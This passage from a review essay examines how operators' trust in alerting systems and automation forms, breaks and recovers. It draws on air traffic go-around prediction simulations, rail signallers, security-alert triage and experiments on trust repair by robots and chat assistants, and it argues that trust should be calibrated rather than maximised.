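The project then tested how controllers might respond to go-around predictions. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, by Beller, Özer and colleagues, describes simulations with five controllers in the summer of 2022. Aircraft landed and took off on the same runway in dense traffic and poor visibility, and the standard path for a go-around conflicted with the departure route. The researchers scripted a prediction to appear when the arriving aircraft was 2, 4 or 6 miles from the runway. If the prediction was correct, the aircraft went around at 0.9 miles. At its approach speed of 135 knots, it reached that point about 29, 83 or 136 seconds after the prediction appeared.

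| Prediction appears at | If the prediction is correct | If the prediction is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | No measurable benefit | No measurable cost |
| 4 miles | The aircraft stay safely apart | An aircraft that would have landed goes around |
| 6 miles | The aircraft stay safely apart, but the departure is delayed | The departure is delayed |

Without a prediction, the aircraft that went around came within 1.93 miles of the departing one at a similar height, although the rules require 3 miles. A prediction at 2 miles came too late, because the controller had already cleared the departing aircraft for take-off. When the prediction came at 4 miles, the controllers kept the departing aircraft waiting on the runway, and because it was in the way, they ordered the arriving aircraft to go around. At 6 miles, they kept the departing aircraft off the runway and cleared the arriving one to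 land.

False predictions reduced the number of aircraft the airport could handle but did not bring any aircraft too close together. Beller and colleagues expect one false prediction for every six or seven correct ones, and leave open whether the gain in safety is worth the lost capacity. They didn't simulate misses, which they assumed would be like having no tool. This assumption ignores the danger they had warned of, that a controller relaxes because no warning has appeared.

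The controllers' response at 4 miles also hides the tool's errors. They order the aircraft to go around, so it goes around whether or not the prediction was right. Abate and Humm expect controllers to base their trust mainly on their own experience of the tool's accuracy, but controllers who respond this way would see every prediction appear to come true and could end up trusting the tool more than they should. After a prediction at 6 miles, the aircraft can still land, so the controller finds out whether the prediction was right.

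The project's 2022 report says the simulations demonstrated controllers' willingness to use probabilistic predictions in their decisions. The later paper says, more accurately, that the researchers presumed this willingness. They had asked the controllers to work out tactics for a warning that appeared on cue. The controllers had no history with the tool, so the exercise can't show whether they would still respond to a prediction after several false ones.

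### Signallers who work alongside automation

Rail signallers in Britain have for decades used Automatic Route Setting, which reads the timetable, sets the routes for trains and decides which should go first when some are late. Although it isn't an alerting system, signallers similarly have to decide when to leave it alone and when to step in. They can switch it off for a stretch of track or set a route before it does. They rarely switch it off completely, except during severe disruption.

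In a study published in 2018, researchers watched experienced signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes each and compared their behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire. In a pilot, the researchers had noticed that posture often showed what a signaller expected. Signallers who were waiting for the right moment to intervene sat up and watched the screen intently with a hand on the trackball, while others sat back and just kept an eye on it.

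Signallers behaved quite differently from one another even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Those who intervened often also differed from those who intervened less on some aspects of trust. Understanding the system mattered most to the signallers' trust, whereas laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is.

This may be because the system works well enough that its reliability varies little from one signaller to another. Reliability could then matter to all of them without explaining why some trust the system more than others. Understanding the system is also useful in practice, because it doesn't indicate which route it will set next, and a signaller who can't predict its choice has to keep watching.

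Teaching signallers how the system works might not make them trust it more. Signallers who already trust it may feel that they understand it, or long experience may produce both the trust and the feeling of understanding. A signaller who trusts the system may also intervene because they know something about the day's trains that isn't in the timetable.

### Security analysts and alarms about legitimate activity

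Companies and public bodies run security operations centres to watch their computer networks for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how junior analysts sort the alerts and pass serious ones to colleagues to investigate, while the most specialised staff search for threats that have not triggered an alert.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked analysts about the many false positives their tools produce, and the analysts described alarms set off by legitimate activity. For instance, a scheduled nightly backup might trigger a rule that flags large data transfers. This would be a nuisance alert, since a large transfer did take place, and the analyst needs to know that the organisation runs a backup at that hour to recognise it.

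Alahmadi and colleagues argue that alarms analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and help them make better decisions quickly. This fits the analysts' complaints, but it is a prediction about tools that would meet their requirements, which interviews can't test.

Unlike controllers, analysts can change the system themselves. When asked about reducing false positives and misses, the analysts interviewed in *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) most often mentioned adjusting their tools by hand, particularly the detection rules. They could also search stored data for earlier cases that nobody had noticed when they learned the signs of a new kind of attack, whereas controllers have no similar way to find past misses during a shift.

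One analyst judged each tool by the cost of staff time spent investigating its false positives. This cost is easy to calculate, but if it is the only measure, a tool that raises no alerts scores well even when it misses attacks.

Practitioners also expect a specific reason when somebody dismisses an alert. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) uses language models to judge the quality of written reports about security alerts, with criteria drawn partly from interviews with practitioners. One report it criticizes called an alert a false positive because the traffic had been "confirmed to be used for business purposes", but didn't concretely describe the system or say what the traffic was for, so a reader couldn't have checked the conclusion.

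People can apparently sort alerts fairly well without being able to explain how they do it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of a security operations centre to judge whether real alarms from their own workplace indicated genuine security problems, and to explain each decision. The employees were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. Some of the right answers may have been guesses, especially if one answer was correct much more often than the other.

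This limits what these interviews can establish about explanations. Operators can reliably report what interrupts them, which workarounds they use and what information they want, but they may be much less reliable about what determines their decisions. A controller's statement that knowing the cause of a prediction would increase their trust is evidence of what they value. To find out whether knowing the cause would change what controllers do, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without that information, including decisions about predictions that turn out to be wrong.

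## Experiments on rebuilding trust after a visible failure

Experimenters can also stage a failure and measure what restores trust. Most of these experiments use a robot or a chat assistant instead of an alerting system. They test whether trust recovers after a response to the failure, such as an apology or an explanation, and whether it recovers after a run of good performance.

### How the experiments work

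*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Twente, describes a cycle in which trust forms, is damaged by a failure, and may then recover and settle. A typical experiment compresses this cycle into an hour or less. Participants work with a system that performs well and rate their trust in it. The system then fails in a way they can't overlook, and they rate their trust again. After the system responds to the failure, a third rating shows how much of the lost trust has returned. A good design includes a group that gets no response, because trust may recover without one.

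*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as something an autonomous system does to raise a person's trust after an act that reduced it. This definition leaves out later good performance, which can also raise trust. It also counts any increase in trust as a repair, whether or not the system deserves that trust.

Experimenters have tested six main responses. The examples imagine a conflict alert that has just missed a conflict.

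| Response | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | An expression of regret | "Sorry, this system missed that conflict." |
| Explanation | A reason for the failure | "The aircraft turned too sharply for the projection." |
| Promise | A commitment to do better | "This system will catch the next one." |
| Denial | A refusal of blame, often shifting it elsewhere | "The alert worked. The radar was wrong." |
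| Compensation | Something to make up for the harm | Extra help with another task |
| Silence | No response | None |

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes how some of these responses might work. Explanations inform people. Denials rely largely on inaccurate information, so they misinform people. Promises shift attention from the past to the future, which encourages people to forget. Apologies presumably work by inviting forgiveness. If this account is right, only explanations are meant to raise trust by telling people something true about the system.

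### A small average effect

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 studies of trust repair between people and robots, with 3,763 participants in total. Each study compared at least one attempt to repair trust with no attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that these attempts had a small but statistically significant benefit, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and concluded that researchers need a different approach.

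A small difference between two groups is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, the average person who received a response would trust the robot more than about 58% of the people who received none, compared with 50% if the response had no effect.

People who get no response after a failure may also regain much of their trust, which would leave an apology little to add, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that trust stays low. A small average effect can also come from combining responses that help with others that do harm. A literature review by Esterwood and Robert (2022) had already found no consistent pattern in the effects of trust repair. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises later experiments, reports that apologies in which the robot accepts the blame can repair trust better than denials, and that a denial can leave trust lower than silence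 does. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denials also made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, whether the robot had seemed to lack competence or integrity.

### Explaining an error and explaining a choice

The cause an explanation gives for a failure may matter more than whether an explanation is given at all. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) gave people two different explanations for what looked like the same failure. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, scouted an area on foot in two simulated military missions. A partner led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. The partner looked like a four-legged robot to half of the students and like a soldier to the other half, but an experimenter in the next room controlled it in both cases.

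The partner first guided the student around an explosive. After its next instruction, another explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but causing no harm. In one mission, the partner then admitted its advice had been wrong and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it explained it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity on scales from 1 to 5.

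| | After a success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak sensor:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Deliberate choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The weak-sensor explanation restored ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity almost to their starting levels, but reversed only a little over a third of the drop in ability ratings. After the partner explained its choice, ability ratings also recovered slightly, integrity ratings hardly changed and benevolence ratings fell further. The results were similar for the robot and the soldier. Students found the partner less likeable after it explained a choice, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

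Every student heard an explanation, so the experiment can't show how far trust would have recovered without one. They gave the final rating after walking on for a while without another explosion, so some of the rise may have come from the shock wearing off. The difference in trust between the two explanations is better evidence, because every student heard both and Kox and colleagues varied the order.

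Kox and colleagues had expected that admitting to a weak sensor would do little for ratings of ability, since a weak sensor might fail again. They suggest that accepting blame turned the explanation into something like an apology. Some students also seem to have judged the partner separately from its equipment. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". This separation makes little sense for an operator who depends on an alert, because a poor radar produces poor alerts however well the software processes its data.

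Misses by an alerting system can have either kind of cause. A radar may fail to detect an aircraft, which is an error in Kox and colleagues' sense. But designers also accept some misses on purpose when they raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If the students' reaction carries over, operators who are told honestly that a miss resulted from this choice might doubt the intentions of the people who set the threshold, even if it was the best available compromise. Explaining the compromise before anything goes wrong might soften the reaction, as forewarning did for drivers, but Kox and colleagues didn't test that.

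### What happens when the failure is repeated

An apology for a single explosion faces an easy test, because no later failure contradicts it. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had a robot make several mistakes while working with a human partner, and follow them with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news item about the experiment, reports that after three mistakes, none of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness as judged by the 240 participants.

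A response could recover half of the lost trust and still not "fully" repair it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) also points out that trust may not have had time to recover before the next mistake. And someone who has just watched a robot make three mistakes has good reason to trust it less. In line with this, Esterwood advises making sure that robots have mastered a task before they try to win back anyone's trust.

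Promises are especially risky when a system is likely to fail again. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler responses. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly violated people's trust. Compensation worked best, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. Unlike an apology, compensation gives people something they can use, but it may not help prevent the next failure.

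An alerting system is certain to fail again. The low-threshold system in the earlier example gave 495 false alarms for every 95 hits, so a promise to do better, shown after a false alarm, would usually be broken at the next alert. An apology after every false alarm would give operators another 495 messages to deal with. Apologies and promises suit a rare and serious failure, such as a missed conflict that everybody in the control room noticed, much better than routine false alarms.

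### Chat assistants that admit or explain mistakes

Some experiments with AI systems have found clearer benefits than the robot meta-analysis did. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant based on a large language model. They trusted the assistant more when it acknowledged its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust. Acknowledging mistakes early tended to work better than acknowledging them late.

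Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failures is important for well-calibrated trust. Their comparison shows higher trust, but this is better calibrated only if people would otherwise have trusted the assistant too little. Acknowledging errors can also tell operators about misses, which they often never learn of. A conflict alert that afterwards reported the conflicts it had missed might well lower operators' trust, and the drop would be justified.

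Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche of TU Dortmund compared apologies with technical explanations in two online experiments. In the first, reported in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people used a simulated customer-service assistant for an online shop. The assistant either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. It then apologised, asked the customer a question, showed which features had led to its answer, offered alternatives to choose from, or gave no response. All of these responses except the question raised trust compared with no response. Repairs by the assistant alone also worked better than ones that needed the customer's help.

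The second experiment, with 261 people, used the same four kinds of response. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, the human-like responses (apologies and questions) restored trust about as well as the technical ones (explanations and alternatives). But people who received a technical response were significantly more likely to keep using the assistant.

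The two kinds of response differed in their effect on continued use, but an experimenter who measured only trust would have concluded that they were interchangeable. The difference may not come from trust, since a list of alternatives lets a customer finish the task in one click and an apology does not. Continuing to use the assistant also isn't necessarily the better decision, because it may fail again. Controllers have no equivalent choice, since they normally can't stop using a conflict alert just because it annoys them.

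In Kox and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the partner's ability stayed well below their starting level even after the weak-sensor explanation, and an apology can leave a similar gap. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, the robot's apology strongly restored ratings of its communication but only partly restored ratings of its competence. Optimistic participants accepted a single error as normal and were largely indifferent to the apology, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct the mistake. An operator who doubts the alerts' accuracy will probably react more like the pessimists.

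### Good performance after a failure

If people want to see a system do better, improving it should restore their trust. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested this over 300 trials. Participants had to identify the dominant colour in a display, and an automated aid recommended an answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

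Trust in the worsening aid started high and fell as the aid got worse. Trust in the improving aid also fell and, according to the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the research took place, kept falling for all 300 trials, even after the aid had become completely reliable. In a second experiment, trust increased in an aid that improved from 70% to 100% reliability.

These results are hard to explain by the weight people give to failures. Guo and Yang's counting model includes a hypothetical operator who weighs a failure five times as heavily as a success. If reliability rose evenly, that operator's trust would fall to 0.24 after about 65 trials and then recover to 0.38 by the end. The first group's aid would also have passed 70% reliability after 120 trials. From then on, it improved over the same range as the aid in the second experiment, but trust moved in opposite directions in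 the two experiments. What people had seen earlier must have changed how they responded to later successes, or whether they noticed them.

The lab's explanation is that participants learned early that their judgement was better than the aid's and stopped paying attention to its recommendations. They received no feedback on performance, so anyone who had stopped checking the aid could not find out that it had improved. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) provides a possible reason this happens so early. Its participants judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had seen enough to be confident about it.

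An earlier experiment by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues suggested that trust rises when a system is more than about 70% accurate and falls when it is less. Rittenberg and colleagues' results fit that figure as the accuracy a system needs to start well, but not as the accuracy at which lost trust begins to return. It is also unclear how the figure would apply to an alerting system, which can be right in most situations even when most of its alerts are false.

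Trust recovers much faster after an isolated error. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people rated a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which it got wrong. Trust dropped at once and then rose along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each participant received one of three aids (confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a chance to give feedback), and recovery was similar with all three. Because no group went without an aid, the experiment can't show whether any of them helped, and the 17 correct answers after the error may have been enough to restore trust. The baggage searchers in Wang and colleagues' experiment likewise accepted correct advice about as often after three errors as before them.

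If its reliability rose evenly, the improving aid made about 75 errors in 300 trials, most of them in the first half. The trivia model made one error in 20. An operator whose generally good alert fails once is more like the trivia players. Where most alerts have been false for years, the improving aid is the closer comparison, and a software upgrade may do little for trust unless something draws operators' attention to it. Some controllers at the West African centre said they usually inhibited false alerts. Controllers who do this without looking would be slow to notice that engineers had fixed the system.

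Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using automation only once it is reliable enough. This is hard for safety nets, because engineers often need traffic from the site itself to adjust the settings. One option is to run a new alert without showing it to controllers until it gives fewer false alarms.

### When the error comes and how serious it is

An error may damage trust more at one time than at another, since early experience can shape later trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested this with false alarms in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. In September 2024, 364 people recruited online each looked at 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified. They played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Most saw one false alarm, in which the AI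 marked something harmless as dangerous. It came first, last or at a random point, and was either serious or minor. The rest saw no errors. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

Trust averaged 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last. Trust was 3.35 when a minor error came last, so an error's final position was not enough to lower trust. The effect was clear only in the military role, where a serious final error lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media role, none of the differences was statistically significant.

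Freel and colleagues conclude that serious errors do the most harm when they come late, but their evidence that timing matters is weaker than their evidence that severity matters. The significant comparisons they list are between people who saw a serious final error and people who saw a minor error or none. They list no significant comparison with people who saw a serious error first. When the researchers left out the groups without errors, the evidence that timing and severity interacted also weakened (p = 0.08).

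*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on how much people relied on a forecasting algorithm after it made a large error. An early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, whereas a late one reduced it less and only temporarily.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured trust at different points. Freel and colleagues asked about trust once, after the last image. People who had just seen a final error had no chance to see the AI do well again, while people who had seen an early error had since watched 13 correct classifications. One person in the early-error group wrote that the tool "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". A late error may therefore look worse in the minutes after it happens but do less lasting damage, and lasting damage matters more for operators who use the same alert for years.

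Another participant who saw an early error did not regain trust. They dismissed the later correct answers because the AI had shown that it could make substantial mistakes, and thought a person should always check it. The risk of serious errors can justify checking even a very accurate system. But the AI was right about 13 of 14 images wherever the error fell, so the error's position alone is a poor reason to trust the system more or less. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect of an error's position by arranging outputs to end on a success. A salesperson can do this in a demonstration by choosing the order of cases, although the developer of an alert can't choose when real conflicts occur.

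In *When Algorithms Err*, the effect of timing also disappeared when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. An operator who can only answer or ignore an alert may have too little control to benefit.

### How far the results apply to alerts

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, who used an unfamiliar system for one session. Kox and colleagues' missions took about 12 minutes each. An air traffic controller has years of experience with a conflict alert, and in Guo and Yang's model, people with more experience change their trust less after any single event. If that holds for controllers, one failure or one apology would change their trust less than a student's.

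Robots and chat assistants also communicate in words, so people can understand an apology from them. A blinking label has no obvious way to apologise. The message would probably come from a supervisor or the engineers, and operators may judge it by what they think of those people. Kox and colleagues found that a soldier and a robot got similar reactions, but this is weak evidence that the source doesn't matter much for alerts. Both were animated characters giving the same recorded-style audio instructions, which is very different from a memo by the technical department.

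The timing of explanations is another difficulty. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which people received the explanation while the robot was still deviating from what they wanted, to improve the chance of restoring trust. An air traffic controller watching two aircraft converge has no time to read why an earlier alert was wrong, and the controllers interviewed about go-around predictions mostly wanted background information only on request. An explanation in a briefing after the shift would suit controllers' work better, but few of these experiments leave hours between a failure and the response.

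Later good performance is the most directly applicable remedy, since every alerting system has a record, but hits accumulate slowly. Suppose there are two kinds of conflict alert, equally common. The good kind misses 2% of conflicts and the poor kind misses 20%. After seeing one miss, an operator who doesn't know which kind is installed should think the poor kind ten times as likely as the good kind. Each conflict the system then catches slightly favours the good kind, and it takes 12 catches in a row to make the good kind more likely. A laboratory can supply 12 events in a few minutes, but at the West African centre, which had two true alerts in eleven months, it would take five and a half years.

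### Should anyone try to restore the trust?

In that example, the operator who trusts the alert less after a miss is drawing the right conclusion. This raises a serious objection to trust repair. A failure is evidence about the system, so a response that cancels its effect on trust leaves people worse informed. The good and the poor alert could display the same apology after a miss, so the apology shouldn't change the operator's estimate. If it does, the operator is more likely to depend on a system that is probably poor. Kox gives an example of the harm too much trust can do. When an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian, the backup operator was watching a television programme instead of the road.

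The objection also applies to how the experiments define success. They usually treat a return to the first trust rating as a full recovery, but that rating may have had little basis. The students in Kox and colleagues' experiment rated their partner's ability at about 4 out of 5 after it had found one explosive. By the end, the partner had found one and missed one, and in one of the missions it had told the students that its sensor was too weak. A return to 4 would have been harder to justify than the 3.0 they gave.

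Kox replies that the aim is to calibrate trust, not maximize it. On this view, a response to failure is useful when people would otherwise trust the system too little, and an explanation that lowers trust can also succeed. Kox and colleagues suggest that their two explanations may have improved calibration by clarifying the partner's limits and priorities. That is plausible, but they compared the ratings with earlier ratings, not with how well the partner could detect explosives, so they can't tell whether the ratings became more accurate.

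A response to a failure can help operators calibrate their trust only if it gives them information that separates a good system from a poor one. A specific, checkable cause can do this, as can a repair, provided operators learn what has changed. For example, if engineers show that a miss occurred because one aircraft's transponder had failed, the miss is weaker evidence that the alert will miss other aircraft. An apology or an unsupported promise doesn't provide such information. To test whether a response calibrates trust, experimenters would have to use it with both improved and unimproved systems and check whether trust rose only for the improved ones.

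An improved system can also deserve less trust than people might expect. Suppose engineers at the West African centre eliminated all the alerts caused by duplicate and false positions. Going by the 2023 records, 57 alerts would remain, of which 2 were true. The share of true alerts would rise from about 1 in 158 to about 1 in 28, a good reason to look at every alert. But a controller who heard only that the false alerts had been fixed might expect nearly all of them to be true, and lose trust again at the next false one. Controllers told to expect about one true alert in 28 would be less disappointed by false ones.
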